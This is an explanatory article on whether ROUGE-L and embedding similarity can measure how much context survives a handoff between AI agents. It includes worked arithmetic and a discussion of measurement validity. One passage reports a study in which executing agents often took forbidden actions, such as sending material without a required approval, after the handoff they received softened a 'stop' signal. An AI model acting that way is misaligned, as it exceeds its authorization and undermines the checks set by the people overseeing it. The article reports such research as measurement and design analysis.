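# ROUGE-L and embedding similarity as measures of context preservation between AI agents

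## What would it mean for context to survive a handoff between agents?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out part of a task, often with its own role and tools, such as a search engine, a code editor or a payment system. Anthropic defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop", in a 2025 article quoted by the developer Simon Willison. The model acts, reads the result and acts again until the job ends. When several agents share a job, a handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes the next agent's input.

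Some developers and researchers try to measure how much context survives a handoff by comparing the first agent's text (the upstream text) with the next agent's text (the downstream text). They use two scores, ROUGE-L and embedding similarity. ROUGE-L is based on the words that the texts share in the same order. Embedding similarity compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that related texts get similar lists. Whether either score measures the survival of context depends on what "survival" means, which depends on the second agent's job.

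Losing context is a practical problem. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that dozens of Claude agents had written a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, but only after failed attempts in which the agents "quickly lost track of the project's state". The effort recovered when the researchers moved it to a platform called Prove2Me, which kept a shared map of the theorems for agents to consult when choosing what to prove next. (The platform also sped up the checking of proofs and made earlier results searchable, so a better record of the project was probably only part of the cure.)

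### Handoffs and chains of handoffs

In the simplest kind of handoff, the second agent receives the whole conversation so far. This is the default in OpenAI's agent-building toolkit, whose documentation page *Handoffs* describes a customer-support application with a separate "Refund Agent". A developer can add a filter that removes part of the history, such as the records of tool use. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* contrasts handoffs with an arrangement in which a manager agent keeps control of the final answer and calls helpers for small jobs, such as summarizing.

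Histories get long, though, so the next agent often gets a short text instead. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, uses "handoff" in this narrower sense, where an agent compresses what it has learned into a short text and its successor continues from that text instead of from the experience. Information can then be lost before there are two texts to compare. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes diagnostic runs in which several worker agents investigate a fault and a later step writes the verdict. If a worker does not pass on a finding, it is lost even though the work was done. A downstream text could then match the upstream text word for word while both lack the finding.

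Liu studied chains of eight agents, each handing off to the next, in 56 small text games with hidden rules. Each agent played one round and wrote a note of at most 300 characters for the next agent, whose only record of earlier rounds was that note. After eight rounds, the chain performed about as well as a single agent with full memory had after four. When each new agent received the complete record instead, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not itself hurt performance. The 300-character limit was also long enough, since the designer of each game had stated its rules within it. Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one.

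### Topic, facts, decision and limits

At least four parts of the context can survive a handoff, and some can survive when others are lost. They are the topic; the facts, such as names, amounts and dates; the decision about what to do or not do; and the limits on how the next agent may use the facts, such as whom it may tell and when.

A handoff can preserve a piece of information but lose its effect on what the next agent does. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a company that wants to send out a vendor summary before a deadline but lacks the required security approval. A reviewing agent marks the missing approval as a blocker. The handoff still mentions the approval, but describes it as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The executing agent acknowledges the gap and asks to send the summary anyway. Sun and colleagues distinguish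 "semantic availability" (the information is still there) from "operational preservation" (it still governs what the next agent does).

They also tested which part of a damaged handoff matters most by restoring parts one at a time. With no repair, the executing agent chose a forbidden action in 81.2% of 64 episodes. Restoring only the unmet condition, such as a missing approval, lowered the rate to 73.4%, while restoring only the "stop" label lowered it to zero. The setup exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the executing agent's baseline policy was to trust the handoff and treat caveats as non-binding. But plenty of real agents have only the handoff to go on, and telling them that an approval is missing is much less effective than telling them to wait.

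A handoff can preserve facts but lose the limits attached to them. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) calls the phrases that carry these limits "boundary markers". Some name an audience ("for the coordinator only"), some say whose information it is ("Alex told me this privately"), some mark doubt ("not confirmed"), and some forbid disclosure ("do not include in the final report"). A person who declines a meeting because of "a conflict" shares the useful fact and keeps their therapy appointment private. A summarizing agent may pass on the appointment but drop the phrase that protected it, so the next agent can't tell that a restriction applied. In the paper's tests, how well facts survived a handoff had almost no correlation with how well the markers survived.

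Context preservation means that the facts, decisions and limits the next agent needs survive the handoff. The definition leaves out the topic because a text that keeps only the topic gives the next agent nothing to act on.

### What the second agent is for

The word "needs" makes the definition depend on the agent's job. An agent that only relays a message should repeat its content. A summarizer should shorten the message, and its skill lies in choosing what to leave out. A specialist should add something. For example, a refund agent that returns its instructions unchanged has not issued the refund.

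A reviewer may have to contradict what it receives. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a set of lecture slides from 2026, describes a sequence of researcher, builder and reviewer in which the reviewer "tries to falsify the change". According to the slides, each agent in such a sequence "should change the evidence or the verdict". By that rule, a downstream text that closely resembles the upstream text is a sign of wasted effort. The slides also advise against passing retellings from agent to agent, because source links, qualifiers and open questions disappear first. This is teaching advice, not a measurement, but it fits Liu's result on notes written from notes. The two pieces of advice are compatible, since the reviewer should receive the evidence intact and write something new about it.

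A small example makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose that the upstream text is "Refund order 4417 in full but do not contact the customer before Friday". The topic is a refund. The facts are the order number, the full amount and the day. There are two decisions, to pay and to keep quiet. The limit is that the customer may not hear of the refund from the company until Friday. Here are five texts that the next agent might write:

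| Downstream text | What survives | Useful work |
|---|---|---|
| (a) "Refund order 4417 in full but do not contact the customer before Friday" | Everything | None beyond relaying the message |
| (b) "Refund order 4417 in full but do contact the customer before Friday" | Topic, facts and the decision to pay; the ban on contact becomes an order to make contact | None, and likely harm |
| (c) "Give the buyer all their money back for 4417 and stay silent until Friday" | Everything, in other words | None beyond relaying the message |
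| (d) "Done: 312 dollars returned; a note to the buyer is scheduled for Friday morning" | Topic; both decisions carried out and the limit obeyed; the order number is gone | The refund itself, plus a scheduled note |
| (e) "Book the hotel in Lyon and send the invoice to finance before Monday" | Nothing | None on this task |

Texts (a) and (c) preserve the context, and (b) and (e) do not. Text (b) reverses an instruction even though it keeps twelve of the thirteen upstream words. Text (c) keeps three of those words without reversing anything.

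Whether text (d) preserves enough context depends on who reads it next. It is the only one of the five that leads to a refund for the customer, and it is consistent with every instruction. Yet an agent that read only (d) could not tell which order it concerned, or whether 312 dollars was the full price. A manager who already has the order on screen would miss nothing important, but a bookkeeping agent with no other source would need the order number.

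Whether a text is good output also depends on the second agent's role. Text (a) is perfect if that agent only has to relay the message, but useless if it has to issue the refund. Suppose a reviewing agent had discovered that the customer's bank had already reversed the charge. "Do not refund order 4417" would then be the right thing to write, although it reverses the upstream decision as flatly as (b) does. The difference is that the reviewer has a reason and the authority to object, which a comparison of the wording can't show. ROUGE-L and embedding similarity take only the two texts as input, not the second agent's job, so someone has to decide beforehand how much resemblance that job calls for.

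### What a valid measure would have to do

Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, and they have developed tests for such measurements. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied these tests to computer systems. They separate a construct, the thing one wants to know about, from its operationalization, the quantity one computes. For example, socioeconomic status is a construct, and income is one way to operationalize it. Income often agrees with status, but it understates the status of an artist with a small income and a large inheritance. Context preservation is also a construct, and a ROUGE-L score is one attempt to operationalize it.

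Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what people say it measures. It differs from reliability, which is roughly whether the same input gives the same result again. ROUGE-L always gives the same number for the same two texts, which is evidence that it is reliable but not that it is valid. Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of construct validity and insist that it is always a matter of degree. Three of these aspects are well suited to testing with data.

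The first is convergent validity, which means that the score should agree with other good measures of the same thing. Measures can also agree because they share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach point out that a system that predicts reoffending from arrest records would probably agree with other systems that use arrest records, though all of them would miss crimes that lead to no arrest. Similarly, two scores that both count shared words may agree without either tracking context. Comparison with human readers is more convincing. An LLM judge, a language model that rates texts in place of a human, is cheaper but also needs checking. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to LLM judges.

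Discriminant validity means that the score should not merely track something else. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of some systems in American health care that identified the patients with the greatest needs by predicting their future costs. Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such system and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care, so the score partly measured access. A score for context preservation would fail in the same way if it rose merely because two texts shared a topic or vocabulary.

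The third test, predictive validity, is whether the score predicts what matters later. A handoff score should help predict how well the next agent does, just as height helps predict weight. But an agent can do well despite a bad handoff. When Sun and colleagues told the executing agent to check for authorization before acting, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, although the handoffs were exactly as damaged as before. Good results downstream are therefore weak evidence that the context survived.

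Embeddings have drawn a more specific criticism. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, object to a habit that they call "measurement by renaming": researchers compute a geometric property of embeddings, most often cosine similarity, and then simply call it novelty, creativity or bias. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they stand at a right angle. Li and colleagues ask the reader to imagine an ideal embedding with two separate parts, c for the concept of interest and z for everything else, such as topic and style. For two texts the formula is then

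cosine = (c₁·c₂ + z₁·z₂) / (length of embedding 1 × length of embedding 2)

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the products. If z is much larger than c, the result mostly reflects z. Invented numbers show how far this can go. Let c be the decision, 1 for "do it" and −1 for "do not", and let z be the topic, 3 in both texts. The embeddings are (1, 3) and (−1, 3). The top of the fraction is −1 + 9 = 8, each embedding has a length of √10, and the cosine is 8/10 = 0.8. The decisions are opposite and the score is still high. Real embeddings do not come apart this neatly, and Li and colleagues argue that without extra assumptions or interventions there is no guarantee of pulling the concept out of the mixture.

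Their worked example shows how hard the discriminant test can be. They took comments that people had labelled for emotion and used embeddings to score each one for gratitude. Simple word statistics, which stood in for topic, accounted for about 78% of the variation in that score. These statistics, together with length and punctuation, ranked a grateful comment above one without gratitude 96.6% of the time, and adding the embedding score raised the figure to 98.3%. The example is a slightly unfair test of embeddings because people mostly express gratitude with the word "thanks", so the words and the concept are almost the same thing, which isn't true of an instruction containing "not".

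Li and colleagues also reviewed 17 influential papers that proposed computational measures of social concepts. Eleven fully reported some check of reliability. One fully showed that its measure agreed with an independent one, one fully showed that its measure predicted an outside outcome, and none fully ruled out that its score was tracking something else. The grading was coarse (yes, partial or no), and the papers were not about agents. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) makes the connection to agent systems, where software often decides that a text has kept its meaning if its cosine similarity reaches a fixed threshold. Frias argues that this score actually measures how much the wording has changed.

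## How is ROUGE-L computed, and what does it reward?

ROUGE-L began as a way to grade computer-written summaries without having people read them all. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, estimated that even a simple manual check of the summaries at one large evaluation would take over 3,000 hours. Lin instead compared each program's summary with summaries people had written of the same documents. ROUGE stands for "Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation", and the L refers to the longest common subsequence, the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both summaries, which determines the score.

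In this design, the reference text is a human answer to the same task. If several people have summarized the document, the highest score counts, so a summary that differs from one person's wording may still match another's. Lin compared the scores with human ratings of content. They agreed closely for summaries of single documents and less closely for summaries of several documents.

When ROUGE-L scores a handoff between agents, the reference is the upstream text, which is the next agent's input rather than an example of good output. There is only one reference, and it may be much longer or shorter than what the next agent should write. Lin's tests don't show whether ROUGE-L works under these conditions.

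Some research on summaries has made a similar switch. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, Jaaouine and King (2025) had six language models summarize eight abstracts about yeast biotechnology, then scored the summaries against the abstracts themselves. They treated a closer match as an indirect sign of fewer hallucinations, meaning statements that don't fit the source. ROUGE-L rose when the prompt repeated one or two key sentences from the abstract, but it also rose when the prompt repeated randomly chosen sentences. Repeating random sentences seems unlikely to prevent false statements, but it could plausibly lead a model to reuse the source's wording.

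### The longest common subsequence

The longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts is the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. The words need not be adjacent in either text.

Software finds its length by filling in a table. Here is the table for two of Lin's example sentences, "police killed the gunman" (down the side) and "the gunman police killed" (along the top):

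| | the | gunman | police | killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **police** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **killed** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **the** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **gunman** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each cell's value depends on whether the word at the start of its row matches the word at the top of its column. If they match, the value is the number diagonally up and to the left, plus 1. If they differ, it is the larger of the number above and the number to the left. Anything outside the table counts as 0. Each cell then holds the length of the LCS for the two texts up to that point, and the bottom right cell holds the length for the whole texts, which is 2.

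Two sequences tie for longest here, "police killed" and "the gunman", but only one can count because they come in opposite orders in the two sentences. The method also takes little computation. Comparing a 500-word text with a 100-word text means filling in 50,000 cells, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second without a language model.

### From a count to a score

Let m be the number of words in the upstream text and n the number in the downstream text. Then

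recall = LCS / m

precision = LCS / n

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × LCS / (m + n)

Recall is the share of the upstream words that reappear in order. Precision is the share of the downstream words that come from the upstream text in order. F combines them, and it is what people usually mean by a ROUGE-L score. The simple version of F above gives them equal weight. For the two sentences about the gunman, F is 4/8, or 0.5. Lin's general formula has an adjustable weight for recall, and the evaluations Lin worked with set it so high that only recall mattered.

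Many descriptions of ROUGE-L confuse it with ROUGE-N, a related score that counts shared n-grams (runs of n adjacent words). *PAGE* (2025) correctly describes ROUGE-L as based on the longest common subsequence (LCS), but gives only n-gram formulas for the whole ROUGE family. Jaaouine and King give the right formulas but list ROUGE-L as a kind of ROUGE-N. Lin may have encouraged the confusion by writing that the LCS "automatically includes longest in-sequence common n-grams".

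An example from Lin shows how ROUGE-L differs from ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of adjacent words. The reference is A B C D E F G and the two candidates are A B C D H I K and A H B K C I D, where each letter is a word. Both candidates contain A, B, C and D in order, so both have a ROUGE-L of 4/7, or 0.57. The first candidate shares three pairs of adjacent words with the reference and the second shares none, so their ROUGE-2 scores are 0.5 and 0. A downstream text can therefore break up every phrase it takes from the upstream text without lowering its ROUGE-L, as long as it keeps the same words in the same order and its length doesn't change.

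ROUGE-L responds to word order over longer distances than ROUGE-2 does. In Lin's example, the reference sentence is "police killed the gunman". ROUGE-L gives "police kill the gunman" 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" 0.5, while ROUGE-2 gives both the same score. This is an advantage, but 0.5 is still high for a sentence that swaps the killer and the victim. "The gunman police killed" also scores 0.5, although it keeps their roles correct.

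### The refund example

The upstream text in the refund example, "Refund order 4417 in full but do not contact the customer before Friday", has 13 words. These are the scores of the five downstream texts:

| Downstream text | Words | Longest shared sequence | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-L (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Copy | 13 | All 13 words | 1.00 | 1.00 | 26/26 = 1.00 |
| (b) Reversal, without "not" | 12 | The other 12 words | 1.00 | 0.92 | 24/25 = 0.96 |
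| (c) Faithful paraphrase | 14 | "4417 … Friday" | 0.14 | 0.15 | 4/27 = 0.15 |
| (d) Useful next step | 14 | "the … Friday" | 0.14 | 0.15 | 4/27 = 0.15 |
| (e) Unrelated task | 13 | "in … the … before" | 0.23 | 0.23 | 6/26 = 0.23 |

The instruction to contact the customer scores almost as high as a perfect copy, because it differs by one word and ROUGE-L gives every word the same weight. The hotel booking in Lyon scores higher than both the faithful paraphrase and the completed refund.

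The hotel sentence outscores the paraphrase by matching three of the most common words in English. Any two English sentences of this length are likely to share a few words such as "in" and "the", often in the same order by chance. ROUGE-L gives the paraphrase no credit for using "buyer" for "customer" or "money back" for "refund". The paraphrase does share three words with the upstream text, but "the" comes after "4417" upstream and before it in the paraphrase, so only one of those two can count. (Even if all three counted, it would score 6/27, or 0.22, which is still below the hotel sentence.) ROUGE-L also gives the order number the same weight as "the", although nobody could issue the refund without that number.

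One remedy is to delete common words, known as stopwords, before scoring. Lin found that this usually made ROUGE scores agree better with human ratings. If we delete "in", "but", "do", "not", "the" and "before" from the upstream text and similar words from the others, the hotel booking's score falls to zero and the paraphrase's score rises to 4/15, or 0.27. But the reversal's score rises to 1.00, because only the word "not" distinguished it from the copy. The original ROUGE program offered a list of about 600 stopwords. According to Google's *rouge-score 0.1.2* (2022), the list included the names of days, so using it would also delete "Friday". Google's package, a widely used rewrite of the original program, omits stopword removal.

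### Case, word endings and line breaks

Other choices about preparing the text also affect the score. Most are harmless for summaries but less so for instructions.

ROUGE software usually ignores capitalization and punctuation. Hugging Face, whose library many developers use for scoring, describes ROUGE as case insensitive. If an upstream agent wrote "Refund", an agent that writes "I will refund order 4417" therefore still gets credit for that word. By default, Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score* replaces every character other than letters and digits with a space. This also turns "−5" into "5", so a debt and a credit of the same amount look identical.

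Google's package offers stemming, which reduces words to a common root, as an option. Stemming raises the score of "police kill the gunman" against "police killed the gunman" from 0.75 to 1.00. This is sensible for news summaries, but at a handoff it also makes "refund order 4417", an instruction, match "refunded order 4417", a report that the refund has been made. An agent that confuses the two may refund the customer twice or not at all.

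Google's package has two versions of ROUGE-L, which treat line breaks differently. rougeL ignores them and treats each text as one long sequence, while rougeLsum treats each line as a sentence. rougeLsum compares each upstream sentence with every downstream sentence and counts each upstream word that belongs to the LCS in at least one comparison. If the upstream agent writes "Refund order 4417 in full" on one line and "Do not contact the customer before Friday" on the next, and the downstream agent copies both lines in the opposite order, rougeL counts only the longer line. Each text has 12 words, so the score is 14/24, or 0.58. rougeLsum counts both lines, giving a score of 1.00.

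Whether rougeL or rougeLsum is better depends on whether order matters. It doesn't for a list of independent facts, but it may for a list of steps. The choice can also affect how well the score agrees with human judgment. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared both versions with human ratings of content and found correlations of 0.41 for rougeL and 0.50 for rougeLsum on one set of conversations, but almost no difference on two others.

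### The length ceiling

The LCS cannot be longer than the shorter of the two texts. Putting that limit into the formula for F gives

F ≤ 2 × min(m, n) / (m + n)

where min(m, n) is the length of the shorter text. A 100-word summary of a 500-word text therefore cannot score above 200/600, or 0.33, even if it loses nothing that matters. To get that far, it must consist entirely of words from the source in their original order. If only half of its words match in order, it scores 0.17, which is less than the hotel booking scored in the refund example.

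A system that accepts only handoffs scoring above a fixed threshold thus imposes a minimum length, even if its developer didn't intend one. With a threshold of 0.7 and a 500-word upstream text, every downstream text of fewer than 270 words fails. The formula also limits the score when the downstream text is longer than the upstream one. A specialist that receives a 100-word request and returns a 500-word answer can score at most 0.33, even if it quotes the whole request first.

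The ceiling probably mattered little in Lin's setting, where summaries had target lengths (about 10, 50, 100, 200 or 400 words) and were compared with human summaries. It becomes a serious problem when the reference is the source itself. The agents in Liu's chains could pass on only 300 characters, or roughly 50 words. A 50-word note could not score above 0.18 against a 500-word record, however good it was.

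### Recall or precision alone

One way around the ceiling is to report only recall or only precision. The 100-word summary of a 500-word text can score at most 0.20 on recall but up to 1.00 on precision, so the same handoff can look very poor or perfect depending on the measure.

Recall is the more natural choice for someone worried about loss, since it falls when upstream words disappear. But it penalizes all lost words equally, including the greetings and repetitions that a good summarizer should cut. It also doesn't fall when the downstream agent adds text, so an agent that forwards the entire upstream text followed by ten pages of its own has a recall of 1.00, even if those pages contradict the instructions.

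Precision falls when the downstream text contains words that the upstream text lacks. This makes it a rough check on a summarizer that should only delete text, but a bad measure of loss. "Refund order 4417" has a precision of 1.00 although it drops the ban on contacting the customer. Text (b) also scores 1.00, because deleting "not" adds no words. For a specialist, low precision may just mean that its work added words to the text.

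F can't distinguish losing words from adding them, because it stays the same if the two texts trade places. If an agent receives 100 words and passes on 50 of them unchanged, F is 100/150, or 0.67. If it receives 50 words, keeps them all and adds 50 of its own, F is again 0.67. A developer who wants to know whether context was lost should at least look at recall and precision separately.

### Why 0.6 has no fixed meaning

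Unrelated texts score above zero, by an amount that depends on the kind of text. Mathematicians have shown that when two random sequences draw on the same fixed set of symbols, the expected length of their LCS grows in proportion to their length, and the proportion is higher when the set is smaller. Real texts are not random, but a small vocabulary or a standard form similarly raises their scores. Two 30-word status reports that share 20 words of fixed wording score 40/60, or 0.67, even if the 10 words of news in each are completely different. In a free-form conversation, the same score would mean that one agent had borrowed heavily from the other.

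Good customer-service answers can have low ROUGE-L scores. *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (Cooray, Sumanathilaka and Raju, 2026) compared twelve models' replies to 36,669 customer messages with reference replies. The models' average ROUGE-L scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.40, so all twelve would have fallen below a threshold of 0.5. GPT-4.1, which human raters liked best of the eight models they judged, scored 0.30, while a much smaller model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.38. The smaller model had an advantage because the researchers had trained it on replies prepared in the same way as the references, and it had presumably picked up their style.

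The programs that researchers use to compute ROUGE can also give inconsistent scores, as Grusky (2023) documented in *Rogue Scores*. Jaaouine and King used the rouge package, whose developers warn that its results may differ slightly from those of the original program. Since they used it for all their prompts, it should not affect the direction of their results much, but their scores may not be strictly comparable with scores from other software.

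ROUGE-L implementations have become somewhat more consistent. Google designed its package to reproduce the results of the original program, and Hugging Face's library runs Google's code. But scores still depend on whether the user chooses rougeL or rougeLsum and whether stemming is on. Lightning AI's version also lets users replace the rule that divides a text into words. TensorFlow's *TF.Text Metrics* defines ROUGE-L as a weighted mean of precision and recall, so its scores also depend on the weight.

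Researchers often don't report such choices. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) examined INLG and ACL conference papers that used existing software to compute automatic scores. The papers named the software for only 34.2% of the scores at INLG and 42.6% at ACL. Even reporting every setting may not make scores comparable. *SafetyRepro* (2026), which studied safety tests rather than ROUGE, ran one model on the same test with nominally the same settings in three popular evaluation packages and got results up to 22 points apart. Two teams that both report a ROUGE-L of 0.6 at their handoffs may therefore have measured different things. Their numbers can be safely compared only if both teams score the same texts with the same code.

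## How is embedding similarity computed, and what does a given value mean?

Embedding similarity is meant to give a high score to a faithful paraphrase, which ROUGE-L scores low. An encoder model turns each text into a vector called an embedding, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. Texts with related meanings should get a high score even if they have no words in common.

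### From words to one number

One widely used encoder is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that anyone can download. According to Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2*, the model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes a vector of 384 numbers for each token. The vector also depends on the surrounding text, so "order" gets different numbers in "refund order 4417" and "in alphabetical order". The software then averages the token vectors into one vector for the whole text, a step called pooling, and scales the result to a length of 1. Scaling makes the cosine easy to compute but doesn't change it.

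*Sentence-BERT* (2019) tried three ways to pool: averaging (the default), taking the largest value at each position in the vectors, and using only the vector of a special marker that the model adds to the text.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with three numbers per vector instead of 384. Suppose that the upstream text is "refund buyer" and the downstream text is "repay customer", and that their tokens have these invented vectors:

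| Text | First token | Second token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "refund buyer" | (2, 3, 1) | (0, 1, 3) | (1, 2, 2) |
| "repay customer" | (3, 2, 1) | (1, 0, 3) | (2, 1, 2) |

Multiplying the matching numbers in the two averages and adding the products gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Each average has a length of √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, so the cosine is 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89. ROUGE-L would be zero because the texts share no words. If "book hotel" had the average (2, −2, 1), its cosine with "refund buyer" would be (2 − 4 + 2)/9 = 0.

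### Why a shared topic is enough for a high score

An encoder learns from pairs of texts which texts should have similar embeddings. The encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was trained on 1.17 billion pairs. Given one text from a pair, it had to pick out the partner from a batch of other texts. This training raised the cosine between partners and lowered it between texts that were not paired.

The two texts in a training pair don't have to say the same thing. About 62% of the pairs came from Reddit comments, and people who reply to each other on Reddit often disagree. Other pairs matched a question with its answer, a title with its abstract, or a scientific paper with one that it cites. *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training* reports that E5, another family of encoders, learned from similar material, including question-and-answer sites and scientific papers.

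The wrong answers in this exercise were mostly random texts, so the encoder could usually rule them out by topic alone. It was trained much less on separating two texts that discuss the same refund but give different instructions.

In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) trained four encoders on extra examples in which a small edit changed a sentence's meaning. The encoders got better at separating some kinds of edited sentences from the originals, but search quality on collections they had not trained on fell by 8–9% for three of them and by 40% for the fourth. Ralev and colleagues argue that this conflict is built into the method, because a single vector has to be close to everything on its topic but far from texts that differ in one crucial word. If they are right, giving more weight to topic than to exact meaning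 is part of what makes these encoders good at search.

### Matching token by token

BERTScore is a related measure that skips pooling and compares every token vector in one text with every token vector in the other, keeping the highest cosine similarity for each token. Recall is the average of these values for the upstream tokens, precision is the average for the downstream tokens, and F combines them as in ROUGE-L. In the invented example, "refund" matches "repay" with a cosine of 0.93 and "buyer" matches "customer" with 0.90, so BERTScore is 0.91.

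That is close to the pooled score of 0.89, but the two scores can differ more. A text whose two tokens have the vectors (2, 1, 3) and (0, 3, 1) has an average of (1, 2, 2), the same as "refund buyer". The pooled cosine between the two texts is therefore 1.00, although none of their tokens match exactly. The BERTScore for this pair is 0.85.

BERTScore also has problems. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, compared cosines of token vectors from BERT, an older language model, with human judgments. Cosine underestimated similarity for frequent words, even when the same word appeared in both contexts. BERTScore also chooses the best match for each token separately, which captures little of how the tokens fit together. Ralev and colleagues tested MaxSim, a search method that works in much the same way, and found that it ranked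 search results well but gave near-perfect scores even when a small edit had changed a sentence's meaning.

Embedding similarity usually means the pooled version, which is cheaper because software needs to store only one vector per text.

### One changed sentence among twenty

Averaging makes small changes hard to see in long texts. Suppose an upstream text has 20 equally long sentences, each with a vector of length 1, and its embedding is the average of the 20 vectors. The next agent copies 19 sentences and replaces the last with an unrelated one whose vector is perpendicular to all the others.

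How much the cosine falls depends on how alike the original sentences were. If they had nothing in common, so that all their vectors stood at right angles to each other, the cosine is 19/20, or 0.95. If they were so similar that they all had the same vector, it is

19 / √(19² + 1²) = 0.999

An agent's output on a single task probably lies between these extremes. In the second case, if the new sentence's vector points in exactly the opposite direction from the old one's, the average vector gets shorter but keeps its direction, so the cosine is 1.00.

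Real encoders don't follow this arithmetic exactly, because each token's vector depends on the text around it, so replacing one sentence also changes the vectors of its neighbors. But the replaced sentence still contributes only a twentieth of the tokens, even if it is the instruction not to contact the customer. ROUGE-L is no better, since replacing one sentence in twenty lowers it only to about 0.95.

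### Text beyond the limit

A change near the end of a long text may not affect the score, because encoders accept a limited number of tokens and software usually cuts off the rest. The limit for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is 256 tokens, according to *Computing Embeddings*, a page in the documentation for Sentence Transformers, the library most people use to run the model. The same page equates 512 tokens with about 300–400 English words, so 256 tokens is roughly 150–200 words, and truncation would remove about nine-tenths of a 2,000-word output. If two such outputs have the same first 256 tokens, perhaps because both begin by restating the task, their cosine is 1.00 no matter what follows.

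The library gives no warning when it cuts text to the encoder's token limit, as one user complained on Hugging Face. Aarsen, who helps maintain the library, replied in *"max_seq_length": 512 in sentence_bert_config.json* that the limit was deliberate, because the encoder had trained on short texts (cut at 128 tokens) and would not necessarily handle longer ones well. Aarsen also ran a search test on a collection of Covid-19 documents with different limits. Search quality was 0.461 with 512 tokens, 0.472 with 256, and 0.597, the best result, with 32.

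Search worked better with the first twenty or so words than with the first few hundred, presumably because they were enough to identify the topic. This is a problem for checking handoffs, where the details matter and may come last.

The cut-off point also depends on the software. In *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, Aarsen says that only Sentence Transformers applies the 256-token limit. Developers who run the encoder directly through Hugging Face's Transformers library get 512 tokens. The same encoder can therefore give the same two long texts different scores, depending on the library.

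Developers can choose an encoder with a longer input limit, but then each sentence makes up a smaller part of the average. They can also split both texts into pieces and compare those, which reduces both problems. But they must then decide which upstream piece to compare with which downstream piece, and a summary may draw on several upstream pieces.

### Every encoder has its own scale

It is tempting to read a cosine of 0.7 as "70% preserved" and a cosine of 0 as "nothing in common". But unrelated texts often score well above 0. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the average cosine between randomly paired texts for nineteen encoders. These are five of them:

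| Encoder | Average cosine of random pairs |
|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.02 |
| BGE-base | 0.32 |
| BERT-base | 0.55 |
| E5-large | 0.70 |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 |

Average similarity is high when all of an encoder's vectors share a large component, whatever the text. GPT-2, an old text generator that was not trained to compare sentences, is an extreme case. One of the 768 numbers in each vector accounts for 41% of the variation among its vectors, and almost any two texts look identical when their GPT-2 vectors are compared.

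Suppose a developer sets a threshold of 0.7. With E5-large, an average pair of random texts scores 0.696 and almost passes. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2, "The weather is lovely today" and "It's so sunny outside!" fail, because their cosine similarity is 0.67 in Sentence Transformers' example. A threshold that works for one encoder may be useless for another, so a developer who switches encoders has to choose the threshold again.

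A high cosine is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated texts score with the same encoder and what a rewrite scores when it loses something important. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had language models polish human-written texts and used embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 to check whether the meaning survived. They reported that 87% of the cosines were above 0.95. The rewrites probably did keep most of the content, but some lost details. In one example, a person struggles against leather straps that hold their wrists and legs to a wooden chair, and a rewrite for conciseness mentions only "the straps binding me to the chair". This does no harm in a story, but the details cut from a handoff may be the ones the next agent needs.

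A simple adjustment is to subtract the encoder's average for random pairs and stretch what remains:

adjusted score = (cosine − random average) / (1 − random average)

After rescaling, a cosine of 0.85 stays at 0.85 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 but becomes 0.51 for E5-large. Rescaling puts unrelated texts near 0 for both encoders, but a score of 0.5 may still mean something different for each. Determining whether it does requires comparing the scores with human ratings.

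### What human ratings correspond to 0.6?

In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) simulated an online technology forum with AI agents and used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to measure how closely the agents' posts resembled real ones. To interpret the cosines, they ran the encoder on 1,379 sentence pairs from the Semantic Textual Similarity (STS) Benchmark and compared the results with people's existing ratings of how similar each pair was in meaning.

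The encoder ranked the pairs much as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.82 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). Human ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a median of 0.42 for pairs with cosines between 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.60 for pairs with cosines between 0.6 and 0.7. Tomašević and colleagues describe the first group as sentences that share some details without being equivalent, and the second as "roughly equivalent but differ in important information".

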